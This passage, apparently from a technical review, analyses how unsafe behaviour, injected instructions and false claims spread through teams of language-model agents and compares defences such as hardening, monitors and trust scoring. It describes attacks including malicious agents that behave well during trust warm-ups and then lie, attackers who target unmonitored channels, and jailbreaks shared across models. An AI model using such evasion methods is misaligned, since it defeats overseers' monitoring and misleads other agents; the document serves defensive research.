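A defender can use the same score with agents saved in place of spread. Suppose an unsafe norm may spread through the software team as easily as the gun-rights post that Baumann and Starnini tested, or as reluctantly as "Migration must be stopped". Suppose also that it is equally likely to enter at the Browser or at Intake. These are the results of hardening one agent:

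| Hardened agent | Saved if the norm spreads easily | Saved if agents resist it | Lowest share of the best choice | Largest shortfall from the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 4.09 | at most 0.18 | at most 29% | at most 0.62 |
| Retriever | 3.00 | 0.62 | 73% | 1.09 |

The robust score favours the Retriever, although the Planner does badly only when the norm hardly spreads and less than one agent is at stake. He and Kempe mention an alternative by Lowalekar and colleagues, which minimises the largest shortfall, and the Planner is better by that standard. The shortfall is probably the better measure for a defender, because the harm depends on how many agents adopt the behaviour, not on the share of possible savings achieved.

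Finding the set with the best robust score is harder than ordinary seeding. He and Kempe prove that guaranteeing a score within a factor of about n^(1−ε) of the best is NP-hard, unless the planner may exceed the budget by a factor of about ln |Σ|. Their proof doesn't directly cover the linear threshold model. It relies on many channels that each convert the same agent with certainty, which that model rules out because the weights into an agent add up to at most 1.

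Greedy selection can fail when, for example, two hubs can each reach the same 100 agents but only one hub's messages work, and the planner doesn't know which. The planner should seed both hubs. But a greedy method that tries to raise the worst case one seed at a time picks other agents, because adding either hub alone doesn't help if only the other one works. In He and Kempe's test, this method scored 0.038, while their own algorithm scored 0.985.

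Their algorithm, Saturate Greedy, sets a target c and counts each possibility's ratio only up to c, so a very good result in one case can't make up for a bad one in another. The sum of these capped ratios has diminishing returns, so greedy selection can raise it efficiently. The algorithm then tries a higher or lower target, depending on how many seeds it needed. It achieves 63% of the best robust score, minus a small error γ, with up to 1 + ln |Σ| + ln(3/γ) times the original budget. With ten possibilities and γ = 0.1, that factor is 6.7. An operator with a budget of three agents might therefore have to harden twenty, which could be every agent in the deployment.

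In practice, He and Kempe needed far fewer extra seeds. They used retweet networks for five topics on Twitter and monthly networks of links between blogs and news sites. With 50% more seeds, all their methods did at least as well as the best plan of the original size for the correct network, and the simple methods came close to Saturate Greedy. The possible networks probably resembled each other, which made the task easier. The responses to Baumann and Starnini's posts differed much more.

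The guarantee also carries over to protection only if the number of agents saved has diminishing returns under every possibility. This condition holds when thresholds are random and independent and the operator is unsure about the weights or the entry point, but not when the response curves are S-shaped. In a small deployment, the operator can avoid the problem by testing every set of agents under every possibility. Choosing three agents from twenty under ten possibilities takes 11,400 evaluations.

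### When the operator knows only a range

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in another paper called *Robust Influence Maximization*, give each channel of an independent cascade a range that contains its true probability. They run greedy selection twice, once with every probability at its lowest value and once with every probability at its highest, and keep whichever seed set spreads further at the lowest values. Dividing that spread by the greedy spread at the highest values gives a ratio α, and the chosen seeds are guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of α times the best possible spread. The planner can calculate this bound to judge whether the plan is good enough.

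A defender can't copy this check directly. It works because spread always grows with the probabilities, but the number of agents saved by hardening may not grow with them. In the earlier example of two relays with the same target, hardening one relay saved fewer agents when transmission was nearly certain.

Even narrow ranges for the probabilities can leave a planner with almost no guarantee of a good result. Chen and colleagues consider two random networks of equal size, both close to the point where small cascades become large ones. A planner with one seed must put it in one of them. The true probabilities may be just too low for a large cascade in that network and just high enough in the other. The seed then achieves a tiny fraction of the best possible spread, although the ranges were only about 1/n wide. Randomising the choice doesn't solve this in the worst case. So before comparing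 individual agents, an operator should check whether the deployment is close to such a tipping point, where small measurement errors matter most.

More measurement narrows the ranges, but measuring every channel equally is wasteful. For a network the size of the software team, one of Chen and colleagues' formulas gives a worst-case requirement of over nine million trials per channel to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a result within 10% of greedy selection's usual 63%. They did better by simulating cascades from the current best seeds and measuring the channels those cascades used. A defender could likewise focus measurement on the channels that simulated attacks use most.

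Errors in the estimated probabilities of spread matter when they are correlated, as they might be if all the agents run on the same model. He and Kempe point out that independent errors with a known distribution make no difference in the independent cascade model, because the planner can replace each probability with its average and get exactly the same spread.

### One threshold for every agent

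Agents that share a base model may fail on the same inputs, even when they are meant to check each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this monoculture collapse, and describes a single base model as the usual choice because several models cost more and are harder to maintain.

Suppose all agents in the software team share one threshold, drawn once from 0 to 1, and the unsafe behaviour enters at the Browser. If the threshold is at most 1/2, the Retriever converts the Planner and the Writer, and the cascade reaches seven agents. If the threshold is higher, the cascade stops at two. The average is 4.5, close to the 4.83 for independent thresholds, but a shared threshold always produces seven or two compromised agents, so an operator's plan for four or five would fit neither outcome.

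Hardening the Retriever saves six agents when the threshold is low and one when it is high, or 3.5 on average. Hardening the Planner saves none when the threshold is above 1/2. Between 1/3 and 1/2 it saves four, because the Writer still adopts but can't convert the Deployer by itself. At 1/3 or below it saves three, because the Deployer adopts too. The average is 4 × 1/6 + 3 × 1/3, or about 1.67. If Intake is an equally likely entry point, the Planner is again the better choice, saving 2.08 agents on average, compared with 1.75 for the Retriever.

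A shared threshold leaves the order of these two agents unchanged but removes the guarantee for greedy selection. When unsafe behaviour enters at the Browser, hardening only the Coder or only the Writer saves 0.5 agents on average. Hardening both saves 1.17, more than the two separate savings combined, because the Tester alone can't convert the Deployer when the threshold is above 1/3. Diminishing returns therefore depend on the thresholds being independent as well as random.

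A shared threshold lets the operator learn about every agent by measuring one. It also makes past incidents more informative. If a cascade stopped at the Retriever, the common threshold must be above 1/2, and the whole team should resist the same message next time. Real agents won't share a threshold exactly, since Banerjee and Moghaddas found that an agent's instructions could change its threshold more than anything else they varied. A more realistic model might have one unknown baseline threshold for each language model and a measured adjustment for each role. *Robust Influence Maximization for Hyperparametric Models* (2019) develops robust seeding for this kind of problem, in which a few common parameters determine the influence on every channel.

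### Mixing models

An operator could run the agents on several models so that they don't all start behaving unsafely at the same time. Whether this helps depends on how the agents are connected.

Suppose a compromised source feeds a chain of three relays, each giving half its weight to the agent before it and half to an honest sender. An unsafe behaviour reaches the end of the chain half the time if the relays share a random threshold, but only one time in eight if their thresholds are independent. Suppose instead that the relays sit side by side between the source and a target that adopts the behaviour if any one of them does. The target then adopts it half the time with a shared threshold and seven times in eight with independent thresholds, because only one relay needs a low threshold.

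The software team has some of both arrangements. Replacing its shared threshold with independent ones leaves the chance of a seven-agent cascade at one half but raises the average cascade size from 4.5 to 4.83, because the Writer can now adopt when the Planner doesn't. Mixing models is therefore most promising along a single route to a dangerous agent, and can do harm where any one of several agents is enough to spread the behaviour. These examples assume that the models are equally susceptible on average; putting a more resistant model at a bottleneck is a form of hardening.

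Experiments give mixed evidence on whether varying the agents' base models limits spread. *Cowpox* (2025) tested attacks on agents that process both images and text, and found that an infection spread less well when each agent had a randomly chosen base model. However, the agents also had randomly chosen memory-retrieval systems, so the models may not explain all of the improvement. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect a self-spreading belief to keep its content less well in a varied population, but they didn't test such a population.

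*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much model variety protects against attacks by counting the distinct jailbreaks needed to break every model in a pool. Jailbreaks are texts that make a model answer harmful requests. A pool of eight models from five developers required 5.4 jailbreaks on average, while a pool of five Qwen models and one Llama model required 3.3.

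They then fine-tuned the models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, after which the average fell to 3.8, and afterwards on answers from Claude Opus 4.6, after which it fell to 1.7. In a separate pool of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's answers reduced individual robustness by 5.3% but cut the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool by 15%. Models with different names may therefore share weaknesses if they learned from the same teacher. An operator should check how the models were trained and test whether one attack works on several of them. The attack counts are upper limits, because a better search might find attacks that break more models at once.

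Mixing models doesn't help much against an attack that works on all of them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack that spreads through the files and other artifacts agents exchange. In populations of 30 agents, it reached 90–100% of those running on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77–97% on Kimi-K2.6 and 60–80% on GPT-5.6 Luna. About one more agent was compromised every two steps, which suggests that the rate of exchange limited the spread more than the agents' resistance did. Each population used a single model, so the experiment didn't test a mixture, but none of the four models would have been much of a barrier.

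*Contagion Networks* (2026) tracks how a preference spreads between agents that evaluate each other's work. Every combination of different models amplified the preference, while a chain of agents on one model damped it. This seems to count against mixing models, but the layout of the network may explain the result just as well as the choice of models. Agents on one model also amplified the preference when they were all connected to each other, with a score of 1.40, compared with about 1.30 for mixed models whose agents had different instructions.

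Giving agents different roles is a weak substitute for using different models. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), agents with assigned personas changed their minds more often but mostly went back and forth, and the population ended up close to where it would have been without the personas. Using models with different specialist training changed the consensus more. Even different models can come to agree for bad reasons, because, as Fadel notes in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), interaction adds to the correlation between agents. Agents that start out independent may not stay so after several rounds of discussion.

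### A ranking holds for one attack at a time

The attacker chooses the message, and changing it can change which agents are weak. GPT-5.4 agents in the coding team that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied never adopted a belief in AI supremacy, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to instructions to carry out an action. Haiku 4.5 adopted harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, but none of the harmful ones. An operator who ranked agents by their response to one of these messages would protect the wrong agents against another.

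The content can also change as agents pass it on. Over ten transmissions, many of the beliefs kept spreading while their meaning weakened or shifted to something the agents found more acceptable. An agent far from the entry point may therefore receive a message that is milder, and perhaps easier to accept, than the one the operator tested.

A robust plan can cover several possible messages, but the attacker may use one that the operator didn't include. When a provider updates a model, every agent running on it changes at once, so the operator would have to repeat the measurements before relying on the old ranking.

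It may be easier to give every agent some protection. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to agents' instructions warning them about ideas that try to spread themselves. The warning stopped the injected instructions they tested, and it still worked when they reran their automated search to find instructions that would defeat it. Warned agents often persuaded a compromised partner to delete the instruction. If a warning is enough, the operator doesn't have to choose which agents to protect from this kind of attack. But it probably wouldn't stop agents from imitating an unsafe norm, because a norm need not contain a request to spread it. Every agent would also share the warning's weaknesses.

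### Acting early

Hardening an agent saves fewer agents once a cascade has begun. In the software team with every threshold at 0.5 and entry at the Browser, hardening the Retriever before the attack saves six agents. Once the Retriever has adopted the unsafe behaviour, the best single choice is to harden the Planner, which saves four. One step later, the Planner and the Writer have adopted it too, and hardening any one of the remaining agents saves only that agent.

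The difference can be greater when agents can drop a behaviour but tend to keep it, as Banerjee and Moghaddas found. Suppose ten agents all talk to each other. Each adopts a belief when at least half of its nine contacts hold it and drops it when fewer than a fifth do. With five believers, the other five are about to adopt the belief, but resetting one believer prevents this because only four remain. If the operator waits until all ten believe, resetting five does nothing, since those five adopt the belief again. Resetting seven leaves three believers, who keep the belief because each still has two believing contacts. The operator has to reset eight at once to remove the belief completely.

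### Detecting a cascade as it starts

Instead of relying only on a plan made in advance, an operator can watch for a cascade and respond to the agents that are actually spreading it. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, built a detector that works without examples of previous attacks. After each turn it does the following:

1. For every pair of connected agents, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps to predict the other's next behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It does this separately for messages, shared memory, tools and the actions agents carry out.
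2. It combines the estimates into a matrix of influence and calculates the two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence.
3. It starts a watch if λ₁ and the sum λ₁ + λ₂ are growing while the gap 1 − λ₂/λ₁ is shrinking. Ordinary teamwork may increase activity, but it usually leaves this gap wide.
4. It reports a sudden cascade if the pattern changes abruptly or influence spreads over several kinds of channel, and there is a path through the network with no weak link. For a slower cascade, it waits to see whether the warning signs persist.

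This approach can also work in networks where agents only pass work forward, because the singular values of these networks can be above 0. Xie and colleagues' formula predicted no growth in such networks because their largest eigenvalue is 0.

When CASPIAN reports a cascade, it identifies three kinds of agent. The origin had the most outgoing influence at the start, the amplifier sends out the most influence relative to what it receives, and the bridge both receives and sends a lot. These roles are based on centrality scores computed from influence measured during the attack, not from the configuration files. In one group of tests, CASPIAN identified the origin correctly 86% of the time. It was less accurate for bridges, at 65% to 73%, which may be the agents an operator most wants to isolate.

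Venkatesh and colleagues tested it on 2,908 recorded runs in four agent frameworks, using attacks from two existing benchmarks. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, these were the results in two of the frameworks:

| Method | Detected, AutoGen | Within five turns, AutoGen | Detected, LLM Debate | Within five turns, LLM Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% | 84% | 75% |
| BlindGuard, which looks for unusual agents in the network | 65% | 52% | 61% | 47% |
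| Language model judging the last ten turns | 61% | 44% | 58% | 40% |
| Prompt Guard 2, which checks messages separately | 28% | 20% | 23% | 15% |

Early detection was weakest in MetaGPT, a framework with specialised roles, where CASPIAN caught 63% to 69% of attacks within five turns. The detector added less than 1% to the running time.

Five turns may still be too slow. At thresholds of 0.5 the software team's whole cascade takes four steps, and Lee and Tiwari's injected instruction took over a town of ten agents in fewer than five turns. False alarms are also a problem when attacks are rare. If one task in a thousand involves an attack, a 5% false alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms for each real attack, so an automatic response would have to be mild, such as delaying a release. Detection is therefore better used alongside hardening than in place of it. Hardening agents close to the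 entry points can slow the cascade and give the detector more time to catch it.

### Beliefs that change by degrees

In the cascade models an agent either adopts a behaviour or doesn't. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed a model in 1990 in which people hold opinions to a greater or lesser degree and move gradually towards the opinions of others. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply it to language-model agents that discuss a question. If b_i(t) is agent i's confidence in an answer after round t, its confidence after the next round is

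b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) [α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ w_ij b_j(t)], where the sum runs over the agents j that i listens to.

Here s_i is the agent's confidence before the discussion, and γ_i is its stubbornness, which pulls it back towards that initial confidence. Its resistance to changing its current view is α_i, and w_ij is the trust it gives to agent j. The trust weights each agent gives add up to 1.

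For example, take an agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5 that starts out rejecting a false claim and hears only from an attacker who is certain of it. Its confidence in the claim rises to 0.40, then 0.56, then 0.62, and settles at 0.67. In general an agent's final confidence is a mixture of its starting view and the trusted average of its senders' final views. The senders' share of the mixture is

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α).

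If the honest agents have no stubbornness at all, one attacker who never changes its mind eventually convinces every agent it can reach, however little they trust it, because they keep compromising and the attacker doesn't. If one honest agent holds just as firmly to the right answer and gets the same trust, the rest instead end up halfway between the two. So in this model a hardened agent that knows the right answer also pulls others towards it, whereas in the linear threshold model it only avoids passing on the unsafe behaviour.

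When all the honest agents are somewhat stubborn, the outcome depends on the attacker's position. The table shows the attacker's share of the group's final average view for six agents, with ψ at 2/3 and equal trust in every sender. Abedini and colleagues say the attacker dominates when this share is more than half. The last column gives the share of honest agents that changed from a right answer to a wrong one in their experiments, averaged over models and settings.

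| Attacker's position | Predicted share | When the attacker dominates | Agents misled in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 72% | ψ above 40% | 65% |
| One of six connected agents | 40% | trust in the attacker above 33% | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 29% | the centre's trust in it above 71% | 24% |

The two percentages measure different things, so only their order can be compared, and that order agrees. An attacker at the centre doesn't have to win trust, because the other agents hear from no one else. Adding honest agents helped in the experiments, but it helped least when the attacker was at the centre.

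Abedini and colleagues also fitted the model to the confidence that agents reported in each of ten rounds, on questions about common sense and the choice of software tools. Across six language models, it accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation. When fitted only to the first seven rounds, it accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. Views usually settle within ten rounds, so the last three are easier to predict than they might seem. The good fit also doesn't rule out thresholds. The formula is linear, so it can't produce the S-shaped jumps that other researchers found when they varied the number of supporters widely.

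### Adjusting trust

Making honest agents more stubborn protects them from an attacker but also makes it harder for them to agree when they should. Abedini and colleagues therefore tried having agents trust unreliable senders less. The operator scores each agent on questions with known answers before it hears from the others, then attaches the scores to later messages. The receiving agents are instructed to give more weight to more trusted senders, even against a majority.

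In the warm-up version, the operator asks ten questions at the start, squares each agent's accuracy to get its trust score, then keeps the scores fixed. An agent that is right 80% of the time gets 0.64. In the spot-check version, every agent starts at 0.5 and the operator updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. The table gives the share of honest agents that the attacker misled. The last two columns are for an attacker who answers the warm-up questions correctly and then starts to lie.

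| Model | No defence | Spot checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker behaves at first | Warm-up and spot checks, attacker behaves at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up worked well against a simple attacker. Spot checks usually did too, but they made matters worse for MiniMax M2.5. The warm-up became a serious weakness when the attacker behaved well at first, because agents were instructed to follow whoever had earned a high score. Adding spot checks removed much of this weakness. Even with both defences, though, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS and MiniMax agents were more vulnerable to this attacker than they were to the simple one with no defences in place.

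This attacker knew when the warm-up took place, which the operator could try to keep secret. A more patient attacker might answer nearly every question honestly and lie only about the one decision it cares about. Its general accuracy would then be a poor guide to whether to trust it on that decision. The defence also requires questions with known answers, which are easy to find for facts and some programming tasks but not for judgements about whether a plan is safe.

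### What the operator has to measure

In a network without loops, the linear threshold model and the Friedkin–Johnsen model can give the same numbers. Suppose the Browser is certain of a false claim, Intake firmly rejects it, and nobody else in the software team is stubborn. The others' final confidence in the claim is 1 for the Retriever, 1/2 for the Planner, the Coder and the Tester, 3/4 for the Writer and 7/12 for the Deployer. These are also their chances of adopting the claim under random thresholds, since both models take a weighted average over the senders. If these six agents start out rejecting the claim and are somewhat stubborn, with ψ at 2/3, the team's total falls from 4.83 to 2.58. Hardening each of the six in a way that works a third of the time has the same effect.

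The numbers mean different things in the two models, though. Under random thresholds, the Planner fully adopts the behaviour in half of all attacks, while in the Friedkin–Johnsen model it ends up half convinced every time. An operator can tell which model is closer to the truth by repeating the same attack and checking whether the outcomes split into two groups.

To use the threshold model, the operator has to vary which senders have adopted the behaviour and record how often each agent follows, which takes 18 combinations for the software team. The Friedkin–Johnsen model needs 17 numbers (stubbornness and resistance for each of six agents, plus five independent trust weights), along with every agent's starting view on each question. The operator can estimate the 17 numbers from ordinary discussions without staging every combination of adopters, but the agents must honestly report their confidence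 in every round.

To predict what the Deployer will do, the operator also has to find out its threshold for acting on its confidence. A confidence of 7/12 in a false claim that the program is safe doesn't determine whether the Deployer releases the program.

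## Experiments on protecting part of an agent system

An operator can also find out by experiment which parts of a deployment need protection, without first choosing a cascade model. Li and colleagues' method, MESA, ranks channels, while MAS-Shield, from another group, ranks agents by centrality and audits the highest-ranked ones. Both groups tested their rankings on working teams of language-model agents and measured the accuracy of the answers rather than how many agents had adopted an unsafe behaviour. Li and colleagues scored only the team's final answer, which in the software team would be what the Deployer releases.

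### How MESA ranks channels

MESA scores each channel on eight features. Six of them come from the deployment graph alone:

| Feature | What it measures | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | share of the shortest paths between agents that use the channel | raises it |
| Bottleneck | 1 − 1/(length of the shortest detour), or 1 if there is no detour | raises it |
| Bridge | 1 if there is no detour, otherwise 0 | raises it |
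| Endpoint connections | number of channels at the better-connected end | lowers it |
| Sender's receivers | number of agents the sender writes to | lowers it |
| Receiver's senders | number of agents the receiver hears from | lowers it |

Degree and VoteRank rate an agent with many receivers as dangerous, but MESA gives that agent's channels a lower score because Li and colleagues expect well-connected agents to have more chances to compare and check information.

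The other two features come from two probes run on ordinary tasks with no attack. In the first, the operator removes a channel and measures how much accuracy falls. In the second, the operator keeps the channel open but replaces its messages with filler that suits the sender's role and contains no information. Both probes need tasks with known answers.

MESA converts each feature to a rank between 0 and 1, reverses the ranks of the three features that lower the score, and averages all eight with equal weight. Li and colleagues also tried fitting the weights to the results of attacks. The fitted score did slightly worse on networks not used for the fitting, so an operator seems to lose nothing by having no record of past attacks. They rejected three other features, including the receiver's distance from the agent that makes the final decision or acts on it. Adding this distance reduced the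 share of attacks covered by 4.4 percentage points, even though it seems an obvious sign of danger.

### Results with one or two protected channels

The main test used the customer-service team, running on three small open models. Li and colleagues connected five or six agents through four to fourteen channels, arranged as a chain, a ring, a hub, a hierarchy or a hybrid of these. They attacked one channel at a time by having a language model rewrite its messages to be relevant but false, while the other agents worked as usual. An attack succeeded if it made the team fail a task it otherwise got right.

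The table shows the share of successful attacks that entered through the chosen channels.

| How the channels were chosen | 10% of channels | 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Graph features alone | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| MESA | 33.9% | 42.9% |
| By the actual results of the attacks | 39.6% | – |

Random choice covers more than its nominal budget because the budget rounds up to whole channels. A 10% budget means one channel out of four in the chain and two out of fourteen in the hybrid network. Across the five networks, the rounded budget averages about 16% of channels, close to what random choice achieved.

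Choosing by graph features was barely better than choosing at random. In a ring, these features cannot help because every channel has the same position. In the other networks, position does not show which agent holds the facts that the decision depends on. The database agent may be no more central than the policy agent, but no other agent can correct a false report from it. This dependence can be measured in the clean runs. At a 20% budget, adding the channel-removal probe to the graph features raised coverage by 14.3 points, and adding the filler probe raised it by 19.4 points.

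MESA closed about three quarters of the gap between choosing channels at random and ranking them by actual results. It may be closer to the best achievable performance than this figure suggests. The customer-service test had only 20 tasks, so some channels will have let through more attacks by chance, and a ranking made afterwards uses these chance differences, which no method could have predicted.

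Choosing one or two channels is a weak test of how to choose a set, since there is little room for the choices to overlap. A separate experiment gives a hint about larger sets. Li and colleagues let an attacker corrupt two, three or five channels at once, on eight networks and five models. These were the success rates:

| Corrupted channels | Highest-ranked by MESA | Random | Lowest-ranked by MESA |
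|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 48% | 35% | about 26% |
| Three | 46% | 39% | about 28% |
| Five | 47% | 50% | 42% |

Li and colleagues attribute the loss of MESA's advantage at five channels to the size of two of the networks, which have no more than five channels, so the attacker corrupts all of them whatever the ranking. That would shrink the differences between rankings but could not put random choice ahead. Random choice's three-point lead may be noise, but the success rate for the highest-ranked channels did not rise between two and five channels, as would be expected if those channels tend to lie on the same routes. MESA scores channels one at a time, so it does not account for this overlap.

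### Putting a detector on the chosen channels

Because covering an attack does not necessarily stop it, Li and colleagues gave the chosen channels a detector that blocks messages if they conflict with the receiver's other evidence. They tested this on two models and five networks.

| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented | 95% interval | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Detector calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
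| Random 20% | 14.0% | 0–29% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| MESA's top 20% | 32.2% | 21–44% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| MESA's top 40% | 33.1% | 18–48% | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| All | 34.0% | 16–54% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Monitoring a fifth of the channels prevented nearly as many attacks as monitoring all of them, and used less than a quarter of the detector calls. But the intervals are wide, and even those for random choice and MESA overlap.

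About two thirds of attacks succeeded even when the detector checked every channel. At that point a better detector would help more than a better ranking.

Accuracy also fell about four points more with MESA's choice of channels than with a random choice, although the detector wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless messages in both cases. This is probably because MESA picks the channels the team relies on most, where a false alarm does more damage.

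### When agents share the same information

MESA's advantage nearly disappeared when the agents wrote software. At both 10% and 20%, it covered only 1.2 percentage points more of the successful attacks than random choice. All five agents in that team receive the specification of the function they must write. If the architect sends the coder a false message, the coder, reviewer and tester can each compare it with the specification.

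Extra channels can have the same effect as shared documents. In customer service, an attack on one channel succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain but only 10% of the time when every agent could write to every other. In a debate between identical agents who had all seen the question, the average success rate was no higher than 7%. When few attacks succeed and the successes are spread fairly evenly over the channels, ranking the channels is of little use. On two random networks of seven agents, the correlation between MESA's scores and the success of attacks averaged only 0.19, and most of the individual correlations were indistinguishable from zero.

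This fits a threshold account, in which an agent with several independent sources may accept a false claim only after more than one of them is corrupted, so tests that corrupt one channel at a time find little danger. Redundancy could hide a weakness that appears only when several channels fail together. In Li and colleagues' tests, though, it seems to have given real protection, because even an attacker who corrupted three unprotected channels succeeded only about 7% of the time when all the customer-service agents were connected.

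Redundancy only partly explains the software team's result, because a ranking based on the actual outcomes of the attacks still covered far more of them than MESA did. Some of that difference must be luck, but the team may also have had weak channels that MESA's features missed.

### Auditing the most central agents

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-Shield*, choose agents instead of channels, and monitor the agents they choose. They scale each agent's degree, betweenness and closeness to comparable ranges, add the three together, and audit the 30% of agents with the highest totals. Three small models, drawn at random from a pool, check each audited output. If any of them flags a problem, a panel of stronger models decides by majority vote whether to block the output. When the panel finds an error, the audit moves upstream from agent to agent to find its source.

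In the main test, six agents, one of them malicious, answered common-sense questions. Thirty per cent of six is 1.8, so the audit started from one or two agents. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Network | No attack | Attack, no audit | Random 30% audited | Most central 30% audited | All audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 91.46 | 67.86 | 87.74 | 90.64 | 91.03 |
| Cycle | 88.91 | 65.44 | 87.22 | 87.55 | 87.35 |
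| Everyone connected | 90.93 | 68.79 | 90.07 | 90.13 | 90.41 |
| Star | 91.75 | 68.73 | 85.67 | 90.78 | 91.12 |
| Tree | 90.68 | 65.27 | 86.38 | 89.31 | 90.15 |

Choosing central agents helped most in the star, where it beat random choice by 5.1 points. The gain was 2.9 points in both the chain and the tree. In the cycle and the fully connected network, all agents are equally central, so ranking them has no advantage over choosing at random. The gaps there, 0.33 and 0.06 points, roughly show how much the figures vary by chance.

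Auditing every agent beat auditing only the most central ones by less than one point in four networks and did slightly worse in the fifth. Wang and colleagues report no margins of error, and these gaps are too small to show whether a full audit is better.

Random auditing recovered between 74% and 96% of the accuracy lost to the attack, even though a random choice of two agents out of six includes the malicious one only a third of the time. This is probably because the audit traces errors upstream, so it can start from any agent that has repeated the false answer.

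Tracing changes which agents are worth choosing, because hardening an agent protects the agents downstream of it, whereas an audit with tracing can expose a compromised agent anywhere upstream. Suppose six agents form a one-way chain and pass an error along unchanged. The third and fourth agents have the highest centrality scores, and auditing them would expose an error that started with any of the first four. VoteRank spaces its choices out and might pick the second and fifth. Auditing those would expose an error from any of the first five, but auditing only the last agent would expose an error from any of the six. The Deployer, which was the least useful agent to harden in the unweighted example, would be a good place for an audit, as long as the audit finishes before the program is released.

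Neither group compared its ranking with VoteRank or greedy selection. Such a comparison would not be difficult in a team of six, where a researcher could test all 15 possible pairs. It would be more informative on a larger team, because Wang and colleagues justify their choice of agents by the structure of large networks in which a few hubs lie on most paths, and six agents are too few to have that structure. They ran the full system with 10, 20 and 40 agents, but compared it with random auditing only in the small team.

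Centrality helped in MAS-Shield's test, but graph features barely helped MESA. The tasks may explain the difference. MESA's customer-service agents hold different records, so a channel's importance depends on what it carries, whereas the agents in MAS-Shield's test all answer the same question and differ mainly in position.

The experiments also show that shared information does not guarantee protection. Every agent saw the question, but one malicious agent reduced accuracy by more than 20 points in every network. The agents' instructions told them to be open to changing their minds and to trust other agents' answers if those were more convincing. Being able to check a claim is of little use to an agent that defers to more persuasive agents.

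In the two-stage audit, the small models alone flagged 11% to 13% of harmless outputs, but the panel reduced this to between 2% and 3%. Without an attack, the full defence added 14% to the running time, compared with 48% for a defence based on majority voting.

### Finding compromised agents as the system runs

An operator can also wait to see which agents misbehave and spend the budget on those. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this after every round of discussion. It converts what each agent has said into a list of numbers, then feeds these lists and the network of channels into a neural network that estimates each agent's probability of being compromised. It then cuts the outgoing channels of the agents it flags.

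The neural network was trained on labelled examples of attacks on teams of eight agents, and it still worked on much larger teams. With 80 agents, 22.8% gave wrong or malicious answers after three rounds without the defence and 2.2% did with it. With 65 agents, the figures were 50.8% and 11.5%. The defence sometimes increased misbehaviour. When a chain of agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku faced attacks through tools, the share of agents misbehaving was 20.8% without the defence and 29.2% with it.

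Labelled examples are hard to get for an attack that nobody has seen yet, so Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) use only records of normal runs in *BlindGuard*. They add random noise to some agents' lists of numbers to imitate an attack, and train a neural network to tell the altered agents from the others. In use, an agent gets a high score if it differs from the rest of the team on average.

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard fail in different circumstances. When G-Safeguard was trained on labelled attack data, attacks through agents' memory succeeded 2% to 8% of the time. When it was trained only on injected prompts, they succeeded 11% to 19% of the time, compared with 7% to 13% for BlindGuard.

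BlindGuard always flags the three most suspicious agents, and every test had exactly three compromised agents. This match was an advantage that an operator would not have. In a deployment with no attack, the same rule would cut off three honest agents.

The detector's reliance on unusual behaviour is also a problem for cascades. An agent that adopts an unsafe norm early stands out, but once most of the team has adopted it, the agents still following the old procedure are the unusual ones, and the detector could flag them instead.

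Both methods act only after agents have sent messages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker, so the operator still has reason to harden some agents in advance, as with CASPIAN.

### Attackers who know what is protected

A fixed choice of protected channels is vulnerable to an attacker who learns which channels are protected. Li and colleagues tested this on the chain, the ring and the hub, with an operator who protects two channels and an attacker who corrupts three. An attacker who knew only MESA's ranking attacked the top three channels, two of which were protected, and succeeded 9.2% of the time. An attacker who also knew which two were protected attacked the next three instead and succeeded 58.3% of the time.

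The operator can make the protected channels less predictable by choosing them at random before each run. In the last column of the table, the attacker knows the rule for choosing them but not which ones the operator chose.

| Protected channels | Attacker knows only the ranking | Attacker also knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Two drawn from the top three | 11.4% | 58.1% |
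| Two drawn from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| Two drawn from all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |

Drawing from the top four channels did 3.6 points worse against the less informed attacker and 10.5 points better against the better informed one. Nearly half the attacks still succeeded, partly because the operator protects only two channels and an attacker with three always finds at least one open. These figures are averages over only six combinations of model and network. The chain has only four channels, so the best rule there amounts to drawing from all of them.

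Security games are a way to work out how much randomness to use. In the most common kind, the defender commits to a plan for placing limited protection, expecting the attacker to learn the plan and respond as well as possible. If the plan is random, the attacker learns the probability of each placement but not which one is selected.

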